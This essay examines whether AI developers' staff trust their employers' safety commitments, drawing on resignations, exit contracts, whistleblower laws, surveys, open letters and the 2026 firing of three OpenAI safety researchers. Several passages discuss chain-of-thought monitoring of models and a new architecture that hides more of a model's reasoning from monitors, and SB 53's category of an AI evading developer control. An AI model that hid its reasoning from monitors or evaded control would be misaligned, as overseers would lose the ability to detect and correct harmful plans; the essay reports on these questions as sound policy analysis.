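Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI until 2024, pointed to constant reorganisations. Before she left, she found that OpenAI was becoming more siloed and that it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology. Reorganisation can weaken a safety commitment without anyone deciding to break it. Suppose a company promises a safety team chips for four years, then divides the team's members among five other teams. The new managers didn't make the promise and have their own deadlines, so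 nobody in particular is responsible for keeping it.

Staff opinion is also less informative when employees no longer know what other teams are doing. If OpenAI's former Superalignment researchers kept working on the same problem in their new teams, with more chips, people elsewhere in the company might not have known.

Many employees also own shares, which affects what they are willing to say. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. Suppose an employee has $3 million in shares and thinks she has a 5% chance of losing them if she criticizes the company publicly. Speaking would cost her $150,000 on average, so her silence reveals little about what she thinks, and criticism from someone in her position is more informative than praise.

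But she may also own the shares because she believes in the company. She may have turned down a higher salary elsewhere to join a developer she thought would be careful, in which case her praise is sincere. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could survey staff anonymously before and after a newly listed company first lets employees sell their shares. If public criticism rose afterward but the anonymous answers stayed the same, owning shares had probably kept employees quiet. If the anonymous answers also became more critical, owning shares may have affected what employees believed as well as what they said.

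### Evidence that the companies mean it

Employees who trust their company's safety commitments can point to some decisions that took work or delayed a release. Anthropic says that its old framework pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it introduced the stricter safeguards for its more capable models in May 2025. In late September 2026, OpenAI said that it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. Altman and Brockman apparently accepted this delay for safety, as they had said in 2024 they would.

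A decision like this should reassure staff less if the company was under pressure to make it. Suppose that in a quiet year 80% of committed companies would hold back a risky model and only 20% of uncommitted ones would. By the formula given earlier, an employee who starts at 50% should become 80% confident that her company is committed. In September 2026, however, members of Congress were calling for investigations after the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident could have been ruinous. If 90% of committed companies and 60% of uncommitted ones would have held back under that pressure, her confidence should rise only to 60%.

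Staff can also see what a delay involves. A company that withholds a model from customers gives up revenue, but it may still use the model for its own research, so the delay does little about the dangers of the model inside the company. Pausing a training run can slow a company's progress as well as reduce its revenue. Even then, employees have reason to ask how long the pause lasted and whether managers would have had to stop anyway, for instance to repair a fault.

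There is also evidence of staff loyalty. When OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Leike and Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign. The letter shows that most employees preferred Altman to the board, but they weren't being asked about the compute pledge, and those with shares in OpenAI also had a financial reason to want the crisis over.

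### What can people who leave tell us?

Former employees can describe what they saw without worrying about their next appraisal. They are most useful as witnesses to particular events. Leike knew whether his team got the chips it asked for, and several other people supported his account. He was less likely to know why managers refused, since they may not have told him all their reasons.

| Claim | Evidence that could test it |
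|---|---|
| Leike: the team struggled to get compute | Quarterly budgets, and the requests that managers refused |
| Kokotajlo: OpenAI wouldn't behave responsibly around the time of AGI | What OpenAI does when caution becomes very expensive |
| Sharma: it is hard to let values govern actions at Anthropic | The decisions he had in mind |
| Coxon: companies are building models faster than they can control them | Incident reports and safety tests from several developers |
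| Researchers in the Palisade videos: developers celebrate model builders more | Promotions and bonuses for comparable staff |
| Campbell: OpenAI became more siloed | Changes to teams, and to who could see their work |

A company could release much of this evidence without giving away trade secrets. For example, OpenAI could have answered Leike by publishing the percentage of its 2023 compute that alignment research had used by May 2024, without revealing how many chips it owned.

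People who leave may also have reasons to exaggerate. Someone who loses an argument about budgets may come to see it as one about principle, and some people leave to found or join a competitor. It helps to compare what a person said before and after leaving. In 2023 Leike told two interviewers that he took the pledge seriously and expected to get more compute if he needed it, so his later complaint wasn't a grudge he had held from the start. People with no such record may still be telling the truth, but it is harder to know when their doubts began.

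The reasons people give for resigning are more informative than the number who resign. By May 2024 Transformer had listed eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI, and suggested that the company's safety culture was weakening. But only some of the eight had publicly given safety as their reason, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Researchers at AI developers can also find another job easily, so some would leave in any year. To show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast, we would need to know what share of them left and what share of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months. If the shares were 30% and 10%, for example, the difference would need explaining.

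## What have staff at AI developers concluded from the treatment of colleagues who object?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they explained in public why they were going. OpenAI gave departing employees a contract that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from telling anyone that the ban existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel that equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused, and said the shares he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

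Because of the contract, the silence of employees who left earlier is almost useless as evidence. A researcher who joined in 2023 and asked about people who had left would have heard few complaints, and those who had signed it could not have told her that the contract was the reason.

When the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the clause embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them, but staff still had to conclude either that he was hiding something or that he didn't know what his company was threatening to do to former employees.

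OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the ban. It still had some power over them because its shares weren't publicly traded and people could usually sell them only in sales that the company arranged. In *OpenAI Exodus*, a 2024 post about the resignations, the blogger Zvi wanted OpenAI to promise all current and former employees in writing that they could take part in all future sales. Without that promise, a critic might keep her shares but be unable to sell them.

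In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US financial regulator to act against OpenAI confidentiality agreements that discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained their letter and wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). Whistleblower Network News reported that, according to an OpenAI spokeswoman, the company had removed the ban on criticising it from its departure process. Senators still asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing such bans, and to remove anything else it could use to penalise people who raised concerns.

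These changes should reassure current staff only a little, because nearly any company would drop a clause like this once the press had reported it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity, when many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated.

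In the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former staff at AI developers asked companies to stop banning staff from criticizing them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

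That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when internal channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to know. But without it, a company can ignore internal reports for as long as it likes. The disagreement came up again two years later, when OpenAI fired three researchers after investigating their contacts with outsiders.

All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI left their names off.

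### What does the law protect?

By the end of 2026, some AI staff had more legal protection than the signatories had. The table covers California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026; the European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026; and a bill in the US Congress.

| Law | Who it covers | Which concerns | Whom they can tell | A gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
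| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem | Contractors, staff in other jobs, and smaller dangers |
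| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no rule |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress or a manager | Protects nobody unless Congress passes it |

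SB 53 goes further than most whistleblower laws because it covers some dangers that break no law. But the risk must be catastrophic, which means it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few listed kinds, such as an AI system evading its developer's control. An engineer might think a new model will help criminals steal $200 million from pensioners, even though releasing it would be legal. SB 53 wouldn't cover her concern, and neither would California's older whistleblower law, which covers only lawbreaking.

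The act also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a covered employee who reports that her company has broken its framework is reporting a breach of the act. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. An employee at Anthropic who objected to the new policy of February 2026 couldn't have called the rewrite itself a breach, and would have had to argue that it created a catastrophic risk.

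The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported a concern a monthly update. That should help people who keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. But a developer could easily comply by sending a monthly email that says only that the matter is under review, which would soon persuade staff that they were right to expect nothing.

The EU rules cover more people, but many frontier researchers work in California or London, outside the EU. The American bill would do the most for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

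None of the three lists independent safety researchers among the people an employee can tell, though many safety staff would ask such researchers first.

### What do companies promise their own staff?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, surveys them on topics including whistleblowing. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the reports about its exit contracts. The company with the worst publicity about silencing staff was therefore also the most open about its rules, which is a reason not to judge how a company treats objectors by its written policies.

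In the 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised that employees could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report was about that executive. It also promised not to use bans on criticism to stop people raising safety concerns, and not to hide that any such ban existed. Those promises deal directly with what went wrong at OpenAI. But the anonymous channel covers breaches of the framework, so employees who worry that the framework itself is too weak would have to raise that another way.

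Companies fill in a questionnaire like this themselves, so their answers describe the policies they say they have. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to raise concerns, interviewed insiders instead and reported that many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't trust it.

That is plausible, given how few US federal employees knew their rights in the 1990s. Still, people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the finding supports the charity's campaign for companies to publish their policies. A handful of interviews can show that distrust exists but not how common it is. It would help to separate people who don't know the system from those who know it and don't trust it, because a company can fix ignorance more easily than distrust.

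### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had spent much of the year trying to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can see what a model is thinking. Current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful.

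OpenAI's new model, Astra, writes down less of its reasoning. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra appears to pass information through some of its layers twice before it writes anything. This makes it more capable, but more of its reasoning happens where nobody can read it. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra through its chain of thought.

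The fullest account of what came next is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni wrote a similar proposal with colleagues, discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version with Greenblatt. Balesni said he had permission to share it and had removed the company's secrets from it.

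Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI opened an inquiry into the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

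The table shows what each researcher says they were told. The researchers say the company has not given a written explanation.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had senior support and removed sensitive details |
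| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Wang wrote that she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The three asked OpenAI to let outside evaluators in as promised, keep its models monitorable, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

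OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in an unsigned note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," they wrote, adding that OpenAI would stay "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. They said they usually keep employment matters private and saw no point in arguing back and forth.

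### What has neither side shown?

OpenAI has not said publicly which rule any of the three fired employees broke, when, or what information was involved. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

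Some of OpenAI's remarks make the case harder to follow. Wang said the only reason she was given was her access to the executive's inbox, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings, and nobody has said what the other reasons were.

The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety either. They may not be able to, since they have nothing in writing and no access to the company's files. In their letter, they flatly deny leaking to The Information, but they are more careful about their other outside contacts. They write that at no point "do we believe" they went beyond their jobs, and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both statements could be honest even if the researchers broke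 a rule.

The deletion of the messages hurts both OpenAI and the researchers, because neither can use them to prove whether the researchers leaked anything. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if most careful people use them, using them is weak evidence of a leak. Greenblatt has denied giving confidential information to reporters.

Some facts suggest that OpenAI doesn't punish opinions. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, by the researchers' own count, so signing alone clearly doesn't get someone fired. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that monitoring models through their reasoning is fragile and getting harder, which also worried the researchers. At least two of the three worked closely with outsiders, which seems to have set them apart from most of the 394. OpenAI may have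 fired the three for passing on secrets, or because outsiders were learning things that embarrassed it, and the dismissals would look much the same in both cases.

In an earlier case, mentioned above, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Five such dismissals in under three years don't establish that OpenAI punishes safety staff more harshly than others, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do and so have more chances to break a rule about it. To find out, we'd need to know how many other employees OpenAI caught sharing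 information and what it did to them.

Balesni first called the firing a pretext, but later wrote that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This more innocent explanation is plausible after a summer of security incidents.

### Why the firings can silence people either way

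Researchers still at OpenAI have to decide what to do before anyone establishes whether the company retaliated. Understanding AI points out that they have good reason to be sceptical of the company's denial, because a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. By the formula used earlier, the denial gives staff almost no evidence, since a company would issue it whether or not it had retaliated.

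The company's own account is hardly more comforting to someone who talks to outsiders for a living. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds a flaw in a monitoring tool and wants to ask an outside evaluator about it. She thinks there's a 30% chance that OpenAI fired the three in retaliation. If it did, she puts her own risk of dismissal for the conversation at 10%. If it didn't, she still sees a 5% risk that she'll break a rule she doesn't understand. Her total risk is

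0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%

If OpenAI convinced her completely that it never retaliates, her risk would fall only to 5%. If it instead published a clear rule that cut her risk of breaking it by accident to 1%, her total risk would fall to 3.7%, even though she still suspected retaliation. These numbers are invented, and a clear rule would help someone less if they were more convinced of retaliation. But the example shows why the written procedures the researchers requested may help their former colleagues more than another assurance that OpenAI values debate.

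The way OpenAI carried out the inquiry could also deter people. An employee who has heard that security staff asked colleagues to unlock their personal phones may hesitate to use her own to ask a lawyer, or a friend at another lab, whether a worry is serious.

Some evidence suggests that staff have become afraid to speak up, but it all comes from the people OpenAI fired. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote to remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why." She may be right, but warnings like hers can frighten people who would otherwise have spoken up.

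Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress that cited The New York Times. These warnings and the three firings may be unrelated, but an employee who considered them together could conclude that raising concerns inside OpenAI is pointless and taking them to outsiders is dangerous.

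### The case for secrecy

OpenAI does have secrets to protect. The design of a frontier model can help decide which company leads the industry, and police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. If every employee could decide which design details to share, a company would soon have few secrets left. Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like an employee's in October, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

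In this dispute, however, the hazard comes partly from the design that is being kept secret. A researcher who thinks a new architecture makes a model harder to monitor can't fully explain why without describing the architecture. If she leaves it out, as Balesni says he did, outsiders have to take her word for the danger. Companies could address this by naming a few outside specialists, bound by confidentiality agreements, whom staff may tell anything relevant to safety, including the design. METR could have filled that role at OpenAI if staff had known exactly what they could tell it and how.

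The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

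### What would a published reason or an outside review add?

OpenAI could give the three researchers its reasons in writing without publishing anything, as Balesni has invited it to do. The researchers could then decide whether to release those reasons, and they would lose some credibility if they refused. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against giving written reasons, because anything the company wrote could end up in court.

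A published reason would be most useful to the employees who remain. They could learn where the limit is from "He discussed a model's design with someone who had no clearance to hear it", but not from "a breach of trust", which anyone might worry covers their own conduct.

An independent reviewer could do more, since staff wouldn't have to take either side's word. She would need to see the investigation file and the surviving messages, and to interview the executives who made the decision. She could then report publicly, without revealing any secrets, whether the rule was in writing at the time of the alleged breach, whether the researchers broke it, and whether OpenAI also fired anyone else it questioned who had done the same thing. Staff would have reason to doubt her if OpenAI chose and paid her, so the researchers should have a say in choosing her.

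Twenty House Democrats put some of these questions to Altman in a letter on 29 October, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a firing offence, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members can't compel a company to reply.

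Some advocates, including Karl Koch, who leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, think companies shouldn't be left to judge such cases at all. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff strictly but not its own behaviour. They help whistleblowers for a living and take the researchers' side, but they are right that the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened.

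Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in June 2026. He alleges that it retaliated against him for pressing for safeguards, according to Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that he had warned leaders that xAI's model Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. So far these are only his allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the court may compel xAI to hand over the emails in which managers discussed firing him. If the parties settle privately first, his former colleagues may never learn why he lost his job.

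The OpenAI researchers would find it harder to win a claim under SB 53. Their internal complaints about monitoring could be protected if the researchers had reasonable cause to think the danger was catastrophic. If they could show that those complaints contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But SB 53's protections don't cover messages to Greenblatt, and OpenAI could argue that it fired them for sending those.

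## Do the doubts of AI developers' staff represent their colleagues, and do they match the record?

The people who have resigned from AI developers over safety, and the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, are a handful out of many thousands of employees. Their colleagues may share their doubts and keep quiet, or may think those who left are exaggerating. Even a doubt that everyone shares can be mistaken, so the companies' conduct matters as well as how many employees distrust them, but the evidence on both is limited.

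### An anonymous survey at six companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that had interviewed insiders about their companies' reporting systems, has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University in England. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The main questions take about five minutes, and an optional second set takes ten. The questions cover the concerns staff know about, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people can use. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for.

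Anonymity makes it hard to keep out impostors, since anyone can claim to work at OpenAI. AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is answering, and asks trivia questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people fill in the form, and later removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith. These checks would probably stop a prankster, but not a former employee with a grudge, who would know the trivia.

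Removing contradictory answers could also exclude honest people. Dana, the inspector at the chemical plant, might say both that the owners sincerely want safe valves and that their safety policy is worthless. Someone cleaning the data could easily mistake those answers for carelessness.

AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may cover only identifying details, such as internet addresses. But people who fear their employer tend to read privacy promises closely, and an engineer who notices the mismatch may decide not to answer.

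AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by late 2026. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. This gives employees less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but it means the report won't show whether Anthropic's staff are more trusting than xAI's. Most of the questions are about raising concerns, which an employee might find easy while still doubting that her company would follow its safety framework if that put a launch at risk.

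### What does the 82% measure?

In October 2026, the marketing agency Movchan Agency published the much-quoted figure that 82% of the AI workers it surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). More than half (54%) had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

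The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets a shop's opening hours wrong would count the same as one who kept quiet about thinking a model could help someone build a weapon. It also covered every meeting the person had ever attended, and few people attend meetings for years without ever holding back an objection. Of the working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The two questions differ, but on this evidence AI workers look much like other workers.

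It also matters who counts as an AI worker. The term could cover a researcher at Anthropic or someone who installs a bought-in chatbot on an insurer's website, and the second kind of job is far more common. Unless Movchan deliberately sought out staff at frontier AI developers, its sample will include very few of them. The fear of losing equity suggests that many respondents worked for companies that pay partly in shares, but thousands of start-ups do that too.

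A bigger sample wouldn't solve this. If 200 people had been picked at random, the 82% could be off by about five points in either direction by chance, and with 2,000 people by less than two. Those margins don't include the error from surveying the wrong people. Movchan would need to publish how it found its respondents, how it checked their jobs and how many worked at each frontier developer before anyone could apply its figure to OpenAI or Anthropic. As a marketing agency, Movchan also benefits from a striking number, so it has less reason to look for flaws, though that doesn't make the number false.

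A less alarming result from Movchan's survey is that nearly one in four respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, which means about three quarters didn't report that view. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people in AI jobs stay quiet to protect their careers, but it can't show how many people at frontier developers distrust their employer's safety commitments.

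### How far could the missing answers move the result?

Suppose a developer invites every employee to take an anonymous survey about its safety framework. Only 30% answer, and 80% of those express doubt. These doubters make up 24% of the workforce (0.3 × 0.8). The 70% who didn't answer might all trust the framework or all doubt it, so the true share of doubters is somewhere between 24% and 94%, though a headline would probably report that 80% of staff doubt the framework.

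If r is the share of staff who answer and p is the share of those who express doubt, then

lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is 1 − r, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. The table shows this for a survey in which 80% of respondents express doubt.

| Share of staff who answer | Lowest possible share who doubt | Highest possible share who doubt |
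|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 99% |
| 30% | 24% | 94% |
| 60% | 48% | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

With these answers, more than 62.5% of staff would have to respond before the survey could prove that a majority had doubts.

The extremes are unlikely. If the employees who didn't answer were half as likely to have doubts as those who did, the true share with doubts would be 52%. But that ratio is a guess, and those who didn't answer could plausibly be more likely to have doubts, because the most distrustful employees may be the most afraid of a survey. The true share would then be above 80%.

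This problem is severe for AIWI's survey because it depends on volunteers. If 500 of the 15,000 people at the six companies answered, the response rate would be about 3% and the limits would be those in the top row of the table. The answers could still show what kinds of obstacles people meet. One detailed account of a manager suppressing a report shows that this can happen, though not how often.

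A small random sample would be much better than a large group of volunteers. An outside researcher could draw 300 names at random from a company's staff list and keep reminding people until most had replied. If 80% replied and 60% of those had doubts, the share of the 300 with doubts would be between 48% and 68%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Sampling would add a few points of uncertainty to an estimate for the whole company. But the company would have to hand over its staff list, and one that is about to sell shares to the public may not want to risk an embarrassing answer.

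### What does a signature show?

Open letters have had more participants than any survey of frontier developers' staff so far. In July 2026, employees across these companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi, Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. That would put their combined workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories at OpenAI, 28% of the total.

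People can't vote against an open letter. Some employees who didn't sign will have disagreed with it, while others will have been afraid to sign, too busy, or unaware of it. If Wang's guess is right, at least 8% of staff supported the letter, but from the signatures alone, the true share could be 20% or 90%.

A signature on the letter is also poor evidence that someone distrusted Anthropic or OpenAI, although some signatories surely did. Someone who wants the government to slow the whole industry may think her own employer is the most careful company in it. She may even want a slowdown to protect her employer, because a careful company would no longer have to keep up with reckless ones. Anthropic itself had argued that a developer couldn't safely pause alone, and within about two months of the letter, its chief executive and OpenAI's had both endorsed the idea of pacing.

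A high estimate of the danger from AI isn't a sign that employees distrust their company, and such estimates aren't new. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to what researchers across the field gave four years earlier, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

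The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has more to do with published commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, and one of its aims is to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to the New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. It seems most likely to attract people like Dana, who think that a promise is worth something but that managers may drop it under pressure. Employees who were certain that their company would keep its promises wouldn't need such a group, and those who thought the promises meaningless probably wouldn't bother with it. A membership count would show how many employees share Dana's view, though only among those willing to join.

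The same report is based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. Six said workers were urging executives to pause. Two mentioned colleagues who joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Adding up signatures from different letters would therefore count the same worried people several times.

In 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so the few who didn't sign could hardly have changed the result. But refusing is conspicuous when nearly everyone else signs, so some people may have gone along with their colleagues. An employee could have signed in both 2023 and 2026 without changing her mind, because she might have wanted both Altman in charge of OpenAI and a slowdown across the whole industry.

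### How did companies score on their promises to the White House?

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence that each company had met each one.

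The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), while Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%.)

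A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave no point where they found no proof. A company with excellent security, for example, has good reason not to describe it in public. The companies had also never promised to publish evidence of what they did, except in the commitment on public reporting.

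Some of the points were also easy to earn. Four of the 30 items concerned ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight companies made no models that generate either but received all four points anyway, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Every company got a point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have to describe anyway if they want to sell a model. The scores therefore can't show how much the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

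OpenAI's published record up to the end of 2024 earned the highest score of all, although by Jan Leike's account his safety team there was struggling to get computing power that year. The score and his complaint can both be right, because Wang and colleagues scored what OpenAI had published, and the company hadn't published the budgets Leike was complaining about.

One of the five items OpenAI failed, "empowering trust and safety teams", was close to Leike's complaint. A company passed if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and Inflection scored 36.7% overall. The other 14 companies, including Anthropic, failed, so the item is weak evidence against OpenAI in particular. Trust and safety teams also usually deal with misuse of existing products, whereas Leike's team worked on controlling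 future systems.

The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored every company separately, and their first judgments matched on only 75.6% of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An employee who works on that problem might reasonably have judged the company more harshly.

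### Broken, rewritten or too weak?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a clear case of a broken promise, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Some of the eight may just have been late, however.

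Little is known about what staff think at those eight companies, even though their failures are the clearest. Most of the doubts that have become public come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which did publish frameworks. Staff at the eight companies may have voiced fewer doubts publicly because they have no framework to compare with what they see.

The other twelve companies published safety frameworks as promised, but it is hard to tell whether they follow them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, assess, treat and govern risk. They gave low scores, which they think may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check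 afterwards whether it had kept them.

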